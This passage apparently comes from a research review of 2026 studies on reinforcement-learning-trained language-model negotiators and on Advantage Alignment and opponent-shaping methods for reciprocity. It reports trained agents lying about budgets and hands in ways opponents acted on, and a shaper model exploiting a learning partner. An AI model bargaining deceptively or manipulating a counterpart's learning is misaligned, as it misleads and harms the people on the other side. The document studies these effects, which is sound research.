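The difference from self-play probably arises because the opponent cannot learn. A frozen model keeps acting on false messages however much it loses, so lying stays profitable. In self-play, an agent that gives up coins because of a message earns less than one that ignores it, so training pushes agents toward ignoring messages. Once both agents claim everything regardless of the messages, lying has no effect.

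### Buyers and sellers that train for profit

In a sale, a greedy demand can fail, and a lie about a private price limit can change the price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. They trained a buyer against an unchanged seller, a seller against an unchanged buyer, and a single model that played both roles against itself. In the single-role runs, only the trained agent knew both price limits. The researchers used GRPO and a variant, CISPO, which differs in how it limits large updates. They tested each agent against its untrained version on identical sales, about 320 per condition.

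The table shows the single-role results in the condition each agent was trained on. Prices and payoffs are fractions of the surplus, and honesty is on the 0-to-4 scale.

| Trained agent | Price shift in its favour | Rise in its own payoff | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | 0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | 0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | 0.18 | −0.72 |

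Training taught the agents to use an advantage that models normally fail to use, which is knowing both sides' limits. The uninformed buyer took 63% of the surplus against an untrained seller that knew both limits, but only about 12% against the seller trained with GRPO. It lost money on average against the seller trained with CISPO.

The average price in the CISPO seller's deals was slightly above the buyer's limit. A sale requires the buyer to bid at least what the seller asks, so the buyer must often have bid more than it was supposed to pay. Lies about the seller's costs can't explain this, because the buyer's instructions said it could always buy the item elsewhere at its limit, so a higher price was a bad deal whatever it believed about the seller. The seller exploited the buyer's failure to stick to its limit under pressure, which is a different weakness from believing false claims.

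The sellers' demands also cost them deals. The deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and by 28 with CISPO, which is why the CISPO seller got the better price but the smaller rise in payoff. These lost deals reduced welfare by 0.13 and 0.28. (The payoff changes that Miceli-Barone and colleagues report add up to larger losses, of 0.20 and 0.48, so they can't cover exactly the same sales.)

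The model that learned both roles became better at selling than at buying. Against untrained opponents, it moved the price two to three times as far when it was the seller. When two trained copies met, the price shifted toward the seller by up to 0.19 of the surplus with GRPO and 0.23 with CISPO, so they did not split the surplus evenly. When neither copy knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 after GRPO training and 0.43 after CISPO training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report a welfare loss of up to 0.14 from joint training, but in their appendix that figure is for the jointly trained model selling to an untrained buyer. Two trained copies lost 0.08 in the same condition.

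### How much of the lost honesty is real?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that agents trained for profit become more deceptive even though nobody rewards deception. The main doubt is that the judge may have marked agents down for their prices instead of their words, as the salt sale suggested. Adding to that doubt, an untrained buyer's credulity score rose by 0.46 when it faced the GRPO seller, although the buyer itself had not changed. The seller's messages may have made the buyer more trusting, or the judge may have treated a high price as a sign of trust.

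A further experiment points the other way. The main runs converted each group of rewards to ranks, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues retrained the buyers on the raw rewards:

| Trained buyer | Price shift in its favour | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ranks | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| GRPO, raw rewards | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| CISPO, ranks | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| CISPO, raw rewards | 0.40 | −0.18 |

With raw rewards, the CISPO buyer got a better price than the GRPO buyer, but its honesty score fell much less. A judge that looked only at prices would have given the CISPO buyer the larger drop. The scores of the GRPO buyer's untrained partner did not change significantly. At least part of the fall in honesty therefore probably reflects the messages themselves, but measuring how much would require the judge to rate them with the prices hidden.

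The CISPO buyer trained on raw rewards kept 87% of the other CISPO buyer's price gain with only half the loss of honesty, which shows that dishonesty does not always rise in proportion to profit. A designer who compared only prices would have seen little difference between the two buyers.

### The case for training tougher negotiators

Other researchers who trained negotiators in 2026 treat a larger share of the surplus simply as success. There is a good argument for this, because people who send an agent to buy something want a low price, and an agent that reveals their budget or exceeds it serves them badly.

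Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this view its strongest support in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer, based on Qwen3, against a fixed copy of the same model. The agents haggled for up to six turns over 802 products with real Amazon price histories. A program calculated the buyer's reward: its share of the surplus at the final price for a deal, 0 for no deal, and −1 for a badly formatted reply or an offer above its budget. The environment also stopped the seller from accepting less than its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from a seller that went past its limit. In the grocery sales, the trained sellers did profit from buyers that went past theirs.

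Over the first 12 training steps, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. By step 20 its offers were so low that many negotiations failed. Over the next ten steps it raised its opening offers a little, and its deal rate recovered. It then began opening lower again but still reached a deal in about 90% of negotiations.

On 128 new products, the trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the best untrained model, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Both closed about 92% of deals, but in those deals the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus and GPT-5.4 took 44%. Before training, the buyer closed only 73% of deals and ended 10% of negotiations by offering more than its budget, a rate that training reduced to 0.1%. The extra deals increased welfare as well as profit, and the buyer became a far more dependable representative.

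Liu and colleagues don't report how the sellers did, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Each deal divides one full surplus, so the seller's average share is approximately the deal rate minus the buyer's reward.

| Buyer | Seller | Deal rate | Buyer's average share | Seller's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-30B | 92% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Trained buyer | Qwen3-30B | 92% | 0.77 | 0.15 |
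| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 | 75% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Against the kind of seller it had trained with, the trained buyer earned more than a GPT-5.4 buyer did. The whole gain came from the seller's share, and no deals were lost. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not trained against, it earned 0.23 more than the GPT-5.4 buyer, but the seller earned 0.39 less. The remaining 0.16 was lost because more negotiations failed. The buyer's client still comes out ahead, but if everyone used such buyers, the failed deals would add up, and sellers would have a reason to train tougher agents.

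Liu and colleagues did not measure honesty. In their example negotiation, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the buyer announced that $56 was its "max budget" and paid that amount. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25, then offered $30 and said "I can go no higher", and the seller accepted. Liu and colleagues describe this as persuasion. The claim would count as an outright lie about the buyer's limit on the honesty scale used for the grocery sales, but the lawyers' conventions would probably allow it as posturing.

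The seller acted on the bluff, since its private notes listed the buyer's supposed cap of $30 as one reason to accept. It is less clear how much the bluff changed the price. In its first reply, to the buyer's $10 offer, the seller had already claimed, also falsely, that it couldn't go below $30. It later asked for $35, but the buyer ended up paying $30, so the low opening offer may have affected the price more than the bluff did. More generally, the steady deal rate late in training may come from better-timed concessions as much as from better arguments.

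The bilateral-trade study by Bergemann and colleagues supports the same view, mainly through its tournament of five models without special training. OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. It also closed more of the profitable deals than any other model, 98% as a buyer and 96% as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then conceded quickly. Hard bargaining therefore doesn't have to ruin deals, but it can still harm weaker opponents. In trades with no surplus to share, GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a price below their cost from o3 in 11.5% of cases.

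Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained them against GPT-4.1 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Imitation raised the smaller model's share as seller against GPT-4.1 from 32.5% to 60.6%. It also raised the larger model's share as seller, but cut its deal rate from 97.3% to 49.3%, so it earned less per negotiation. Reinforcement learning then brought the larger model's deal rate back to 99.0% and its share to 40.2%, almost the same as the 39.4% it had taken without any training. Most of the reward was for valid and consistent replies, so this is a weak test of what profit alone teaches. The study didn't measure honesty, but it found that training almost never led the opponent to accept a loss.

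Tabacof and Joglekar's study of sellers trained at several model sizes has a similar gap. The seller using the smallest model gained 0.036 and passed all four checks, but none of them covers the buyer's payoff or whether the seller's claims were true. When there are several terms to negotiate, a seller can earn more either by finding a contract that suits both sides better or by taking more from the buyer, and the seller's score is the same either way.

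### Greed, deception or better bargaining

These results may reflect greed, deception or better bargaining. An agent is greedy if it claims more for itself in a way that reduces the total gain, whether or not it tells the truth. It is deceptive if it sends a false or misleading message that the other agent acts on. It bargains better if it earns more without greed or deception, for example by closing more deals or conceding later.

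| Result | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play in Trust-and-Split (Piche and colleagues) | Greed | The agents state their true hands, then claim every coin |
| Training against frozen OpenAI models (Piche and colleagues) | Greed and some deception | The opponents accept false claims about which hand wins |
| Buyer-only training (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | Better bargaining, probably with deception | Prices and honesty both fall, but the judge may be reacting partly to prices |
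| Seller-only and joint training (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | Greed, probably with deception | Deals fail, and some buyers pay more than their limit |
| The 30-billion-parameter buyer (Liu and colleagues) | Better bargaining, with at least one case of deception | It closes more deals than before training, but one seller accepted partly because of a false limit |
| Reinforcement learning in bilateral trade (Bergemann and colleagues) | Little change | Shares return to about their untrained level |
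| Trained contract sellers (Tabacof and Joglekar) | Undecided | The seller's score doesn't show where the gain came from |
| Self-play in Deal or No Deal (Liao and colleagues) | Mostly better bargaining | The models learn to reach valid agreements |

Two of these studies include dialogues that meet the full definition of deception, in which one agent makes a false claim and its opponent acts on it. The frozen OpenAI models conceded in response to false claims about which hand wins, and the cologne seller accepted $30 partly because the buyer falsely said it couldn't pay more. The single cologne sale doesn't show how often the trained buyer deceives sellers. In the grocery sales, the judge rated what the trained agents wrote, but nobody tested whether their messages changed the other side's offers. The agents may have lied without effect, as informed agents do before training, and got better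 prices through their offers alone.

An experimenter could test whether a trained agent's gain comes from its offers or its messages by replaying the same sales with the offers unchanged and the messages removed. If the price stays the same, the gain came from the offers. If the price moves back toward its level before training, the messages mattered, and the experimenter could then replace the false claims in them with true ones to see how much of the gain remains.

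## Training agents to reciprocate without being exploited

Because training agents on their own profit makes them greedy, Piche and colleagues instead rewarded each agent for the sum of both payoffs, using Qwen-2.5-7B in Trust-and-Split. The resulting agents averaged 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum of 50, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6. The greedy agents earned about what they would have earned by cooperating, while their partners earned nearly two thirds less than they did with each other.

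An agent rewarded for the two players' combined points has no reason to defend itself. Suppose each coin is worth 1 point to the agent and 10 to its partner, and the partner claims all ten coins. If the agent claims none, the combined score is 100. If the agent also claims all ten, they get five coins each and the combined score is 55. Retaliating would lower the agent's reward by 45 points, and it could make up for that loss only if it made the partner more generous later. The agent's training partners were already generous, so retaliating had no such benefit during training.

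Agents trained to maximize total reward have been exploited in other games too. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, small networks trained on summed rewards did well together but kept cooperating with selfish agents that exploited them. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) rewarded one of two language models for the pair's total payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that model ended up cooperating while the other defected.

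### What the exploited agents got wrong

With correct claims, the cooperative agents would have averaged 25 and the greedy ones 52.5. The shortfalls on both sides show roughly what went wrong. Let a be the number of coins a cooperative agent receives on average with the winning hand, and b the number with the losing hand. If the greedy agent always claims ten, then

(10a + b)/2 = 17.5 and ((10 − a) + 10(10 − b))/2 = 50.6.

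This gives a ≈ 3.4 and b ≈ 0.5, whereas correct claims would have given 5 and 0. If every claim was for either all the coins or none, the cooperative agents wrongly claimed none in about 31% of the rounds where they held the winning hand, and wrongly claimed all in about 11% of the rounds where they held the losing hand.

Lies by the greedy agents could explain the first mistake but are unlikely to explain the second, because the greedy agents lost half of their most valuable coins to it. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains at least part of the gap. To find out how much of the 31% was deception, an experimenter would have to compare the greedy agents' messages with their hands in the rounds where the cooperative agents gave way.

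### Asking for tit-for-tat in the prompt

An alternative to training the agent is to tell it to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Piche and colleagues tried this with a model that had no further training. Their prompt for Trust-and-Split defined cooperation as reporting the hand truthfully and claiming ten coins with the winning hand or none with the losing one, and defection as lying about the hand and claiming everything. The prompted model played much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't achieve robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split or in Split No-Comm, the item-division game without messages.

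To reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma, the model only has to copy a letter. In Trust-and-Split, it has to work out who held the winning hand in the last round, compare the partner's claim with what a cooperative agent would have claimed, and check the partner's message for a lie. A partner with the winning hand claims ten coins whether or not it is cooperating, so the claim alone often doesn't show which it is doing.

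Strict tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If Alice defects by accident in round three, Bob defects in round four while Alice cooperates, then Alice defects in round five while Bob cooperates, and so on until one of them makes another mistake. The prompt's instruction that a retaliating agent also lie about its hand may have made this worse.

These prompts are weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, guidance in the prompt improved some agents' results, but those agents also received an explicit trust score for each partner. A designer could give similar help in Trust-and-Split by telling the agent after each round whether its partner lied and whether the partner took coins that were worth more to the agent.

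### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Agents can also learn to reciprocate if their training takes into account that the partner will respond, an approach known as opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first prominent method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they had seen independently trained agents defect continuously in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and were surprised when LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat unprompted.

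An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. LOLA instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step the partner would take to improve its own return. Under this objective, an agent that gives everything away does badly, because the partner's next step is to take more. But the method has to assume how the partner learns, and Piche and colleagues point out that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. This rules it out for language models with billions of parameters.

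Later methods avoided the imagined step. M-FOS (Lu et al., 2022) treats the partner's whole learning process as a longer game in which each move is a change of policy. LOQA (2024) assumes that the partner chooses actions with higher expected returns more often, so the agent can influence the partner by changing what follows each action.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* builds on LOQA. If the partner helps the agent in round three, the agent can make rounds four and five go better for the partner, which raises the return on having helped. It can also make later rounds go worse for the partner in response to harm. With an approximation that drops a normalising term, the paper expresses this influence on the partner as a product of the two agents' advantages. It proves that LOQA's update contains nearly the same product and that LOLA's contains a similar one under stricter conditions.

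### The credit for one turn

In Piche and colleagues' version, the credit for agent 1's turn t is

A¹_t + βγ A²_t Σ_{k before t} γ^(t−k) A¹_k

- A¹_t is the agent's own advantage, based on its rewards from this turn to the end of the game. By itself, this is the credit in own-profit training.
- A²_t is the partner's advantage over the same stretch. It is positive if the partner did better than in the other games that share the same random seed.
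- The sum adds up the agent's own advantages on earlier turns and so records how well the game has gone for it. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes older turns count for less, and the γ in front of A²_t discounts the whole term once more.
- β sets the strength of the added term. With β = 0, only own-profit training remains.

Trust-and-Split uses β = 2 and γ = 0.96. Suppose the agent makes a generous claim that lowers its own advantage to −0.2 and raises the partner's to 1. If the only earlier advantage was +1, one turn before, the credit is −0.2 + 2 × 0.96 × 1 × 0.96 × 1 = +1.64, so training makes the claim more likely. If the earlier advantage was −1, the credit is −2.04 and training makes the claim less likely. The table also includes a greedy claim, which has the opposite effects.

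| Claim | Own-profit credit | Credit after a good turn (+1) | Credit after a bad turn (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | −0.2 | +1.64 | −2.04 |
| Greedy | +0.2 | −1.64 | +2.04 |

Training an agent on its own profit favours the greedy claim whatever happened before. The added term makes the better claim depend on the history, as reciprocity requires, but it doesn't account for who caused the good or bad outcome. An agent that did well by cheating its partner has the same positive record as one whose partner was kind, so the term pushes both to help their partners next.

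A designer who rescales the rewards also has to adjust β. Halving every reward halves the agent's own advantage but quarters the product of two advantages, so the added term loses half its relative weight. Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. They also divided the rewards by 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and by 100 in the other two, so the values of β aren't directly comparable.

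If β is too high, training can reward an agent for hurting itself. Suppose the last turn was bad for the agent (−1), and its next claim hurts both sides, with an advantage of −0.3 for itself and −0.5 for its partner. The added term is positive because it multiplies two negative numbers. With β = 0.5, the credit is −0.07, so the claim becomes slightly less likely. With β = 2, the credit is +0.62, so training reinforces a claim that left both agents worse off. Piche and colleagues found that agents could raise the added term in this way by producing negative advantages for themselves, so they chose the smallest β in each game that reliably moved training away from greed.

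### Practising against earlier copies

Once two copies of an agent cooperate, training gives them little practice in responding to greed. They may drift toward cooperating whatever the partner does, and greedy play would then earn more again. To guard against this, Piche and colleagues keep a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. In each training game, the opponent comes from this buffer with probability one half and is otherwise the current version. They train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to an unchanged language model, so storing many versions takes little space.

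They tested the buffer and the alignment term by removing each in turn, with three training runs per version. The figures are average rewards per round when the agents play each other. The last two rows give the payoffs implied by the game's rules.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
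| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Full cooperation | 3.00 | 127.5 | 50.0 |
| Mutual greed | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Without the alignment term, every run became greedy in all three games, so the buffer can't produce cooperation by itself. Without the buffer, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm, but in Trust-and-Split they cooperated just as well and with much less variation between runs.

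The test doesn't show whether Trust-and-Split needs the buffer, because it measured only how agents do with each other. An agent that had lost the ability to retaliate could still score 42. Showing what the buffer adds would require testing agents trained without it against greedy opponents.

### How the trained agents play Trust-and-Split

In the main experiment, Piche and colleagues trained eight separate agents with the full method. Most learned to claim close to ten coins with the winning hand and close to none with the losing one. In one published game, Bob made a greedy claim while holding the losing hand. Alice, the trained agent, responded with a greedy claim in round seven and cooperated again in round nine, after Bob had resumed cooperating.

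The averages don't show that two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two agents played like ordinary greedy ones, we can estimate the average for the other six by subtracting the two agents' contribution from the eight-run total. In each pair of figures, the trained agent's payoff comes first.

| Opponent | All eight runs | Estimate for the six cooperative runs |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 41.6 | 46.3 |
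| Greedy agent | 26.2 and 30.0 | 25.8 and 30.8 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 and 37.1 | 43.0 and 43.6 |

The first row suggests that a successful agent reaches about 93% of full cooperation with its own copy, while a failed one gets almost none of the gain. Few runs, if any, would score near the average of 41.6. Two runs at 27.5 and six at 46.3 would also have a standard deviation between 8 and 9, which matches the reported 8.5.

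Against greedy agents, an ideal reciprocator would cooperate in the first round, lose that round, and be greedy for the remaining nine. It would average 27.25 and its opponent 30. The trained agents do slightly worse, perhaps because they sometimes claim too little when they have the advantage. They are exploited far less than the agents trained on summed rewards, which got 17.5.

The result with unconditional cooperators changes the most. Piche and colleagues describe their agents as partly exploiting these partners, because the agents earned 44.9 and the partners 37.1. By the estimate, the two failed runs account for practically all of that difference. The reported variation in the partners' payoffs is somewhat smaller than the estimate implies, so the failed agents were probably a little less harsh than ordinary greedy ones. A small advantage may therefore remain, and results for each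 run would show whether it does.

### The same method without messages

Split No-Comm tests reciprocity without requiring agents to interpret messages. There are ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and each item is worth either 1 or 10 to each agent. One type is always worth more to the first agent, another is worth more to the second, and the third is worth the same to both. In this game, Piche and colleagues could write the cooperative and greedy opponents as fixed programs. The cooperative program claims all of the type it values more than its partner does, none of the type its partner values more, and half of the third type.

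The trained agents averaged 109.8 per round when playing copies of themselves, or 86% of the maximum. Against the greedy program, they earned 82.0 and it earned 86.5. When the cooperative program played the greedy program, it earned only 68.3 and the greedy program earned 141.7. Two of the eight training runs again produced persistently greedy agents. Without those runs, the self-play average would be about 119.

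The trained agents scored higher than the cooperative program when they played against it, 134 to 102.7. Removing the two greedy runs in the same way leaves about 131 to 114, so those runs explain only part of the difference. The third type of item might explain the rest. If a trained agent claims all ten of those items while the program claims five, the agent gets two thirds of them. If play were otherwise cooperative, the scores would then be 136.7 to 118.3, a gap of about the right size. Two trained agents that both claimed all ten would split them evenly, so the habit wouldn't lower their scores in training. It wouldn't reduce the combined score either, which makes it a much milder form of exploitation than taking items that the partner values ten times as much as the agent does. The agents' claims for each type of item would show whether this happened.

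*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* had reported a similar pattern with small networks in an earlier version of this game. Its trained agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by a program that always claimed the maximum. They opened with greedy claims and became more generous as the game went on, whereas the language-model agents opened the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating. Agents that open this way lose the first round to a defector but don't delay cooperation with a willing partner.

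### A new learner against a frozen agent

Piche and colleagues also froze their trained agents in Trust-and-Split and trained new agents against them for profit alone. The same procedure had taught a Qwen agent to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, but over eight runs against the frozen agents, the new agents learned to cooperate.

Cooperating with a partner that retaliates earns more than being greedy. An agent with the losing hand gains 5 points by claiming all the coins, or 10 if it also persuades the partner that the partner has lost. If the partner then stays greedy, the agent loses an average of 22.5 points in every later round. Greed is therefore worthwhile only if the agent values each round at less than 18% of the one before it, or less than 31% if the lie succeeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round, the threshold is 50%. Training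 in Trust-and-Split used a discount factor of 0.96, so even a much weaker or slower punishment would have made cooperation worthwhile.

The small gain from cheating also makes this a lenient test. A newcomer that cooperated until the last round and then claimed everything would raise its average by only 0.25 points per round, too little to notice on a training curve, while the frozen agent would lose 2.5. A stricter test would use an opponent trained to minimise the frozen agent's payoff, or a game with more to gain from cheating.

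### How far the robustness holds

With two failures in eight runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. A designer can work around these failures by training several agents and discarding those whose average with their own copies stays near 27.5. Training several agents takes more computing time, though, and anyone who reports only the agents they kept should also report how many they discarded.

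Advantage Alignment also has no strong way to move agents out of mutual greed. It provably preserves Nash equilibria, because when neither agent can gain by changing its play alone, all the relevant advantages are zero and the added term vanishes. The paper that introduced the method presents this as a sign of stability. But two agents that always claim everything are also in equilibrium, so the same property may help explain why some runs stay greedy.

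Among language models, the method is known to work only with Qwen-2.5, since all three Olmo3 runs broke down. Those runs used the settings chosen for Qwen, so better settings might prevent this.

Calculating A²_t during training requires the partner's rewards, which a developer knows when simulating both sides. But an agent that keeps learning from real negotiations wouldn't know what its partners earned. A wrong guess could reverse the sign of A²_t and teach the agent to punish partners that had helped it.

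Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent learns only from its own rewards and estimates the partner's interests by swapping roles. Q(a, b) is the return the agent expects when it plays a and the partner plays b. A cooperative policy predicts b and maximises Q(a, b) + αQ(b, a), while an adversarial policy maximises Q(a, b) − αQ(b, a). The agent switches between the two according to how cooperative the partner seems. Morri and colleagues report that one such agent can get ordinary learners to cooperate in several two-player games.

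However, the swap assumes that both sides face the same kind of choice, which is a poor fit for private valuations. In the book-and-lamp example, A values the book at 8 and the lamp at 2. Judging B's interests by its own, A would think that giving up the lamp helps B by 2, when it helps by 7. Every division would seem to A to have the same total value, so A would see no reason to look for a better one. For the swap to work, the agents would first have to disclose their values. The experiments also did not use language models, and they let both players see the full state of the game.

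### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that agents can learn to cooperate without special methods such as Advantage Alignment. They say these methods make rigid assumptions about how the opponent learns, which become inconsistent when the opponent uses the same method. They trained small sequence models to maximise their own payoffs in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without being told which it faced, and the agents learned to cooperate.

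The agents became greedy if they trained only against other learners or if they knew from the start whom they were playing. Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. An agent that faces varied partners has to work out each partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Because it adapts, a partner can extort it by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents each try to extort the other, both end up cooperating more. The researchers demonstrated each step separately, over ten runs.

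This can be reconciled with the finding that the buffer alone leaves agents greedy, because a buffer of an agent's own past versions fills up with greedy players as training goes wrong, whereas a random pool always includes some strategies that reward cooperation. Having own-profit agents play Trust-and-Split with a mix of reciprocal and greedy scripted partners would show whether variety is enough to produce cooperation when the agents also have to talk. Even if it is, the agents' adaptability could leave them open to exploitation, since Weis and colleagues' frozen adaptive agent gave in to extortion.

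### Shaping a partner that is still learning

Garcia Segura and colleagues show how much a user can exploit a partner with a shaping method. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one copy of Gemma-2-2B, the shaper, against another copy that learns to increase its own payoff. The two copies play five episodes of 20 rounds each, and the other copy updates after every episode. The shaper receives a running count of past outcomes and updates only after all five episodes, so its training rewards it for changing how the other copy learns.

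In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. Over five runs, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its partner earned 0.10. The partner would have earned more by always defecting, but the shaper had steered its learning toward cooperation. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often, held steady for a while, and then slowly gave up most of its remaining cooperation.

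The same method could also help the partner. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most from mutual cooperation, all runs reached cooperation and the partner's payoff rose from 1 to 2.86. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if they take the same risk, both payoffs rose from 1.30 to 3.96. Whether shaping leads to exploitation or cooperation therefore depends on the shaper's payoffs, which is a reason to examine the reward of any agent that learns through opponent shaping.

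The experiments used a single small model, and the agents could choose actions but not talk. Still, the results point to a gap in the evidence for Advantage Alignment agents, which Piche and colleagues tested only after freezing them. If an agent keeps learning after release, a partner could shape its updates, and retaliation within one game might not protect it.

The main result also has little outside confirmation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a dilemma about climate investment, but it shares some authors with the Trust-and-Split study. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication with language models.
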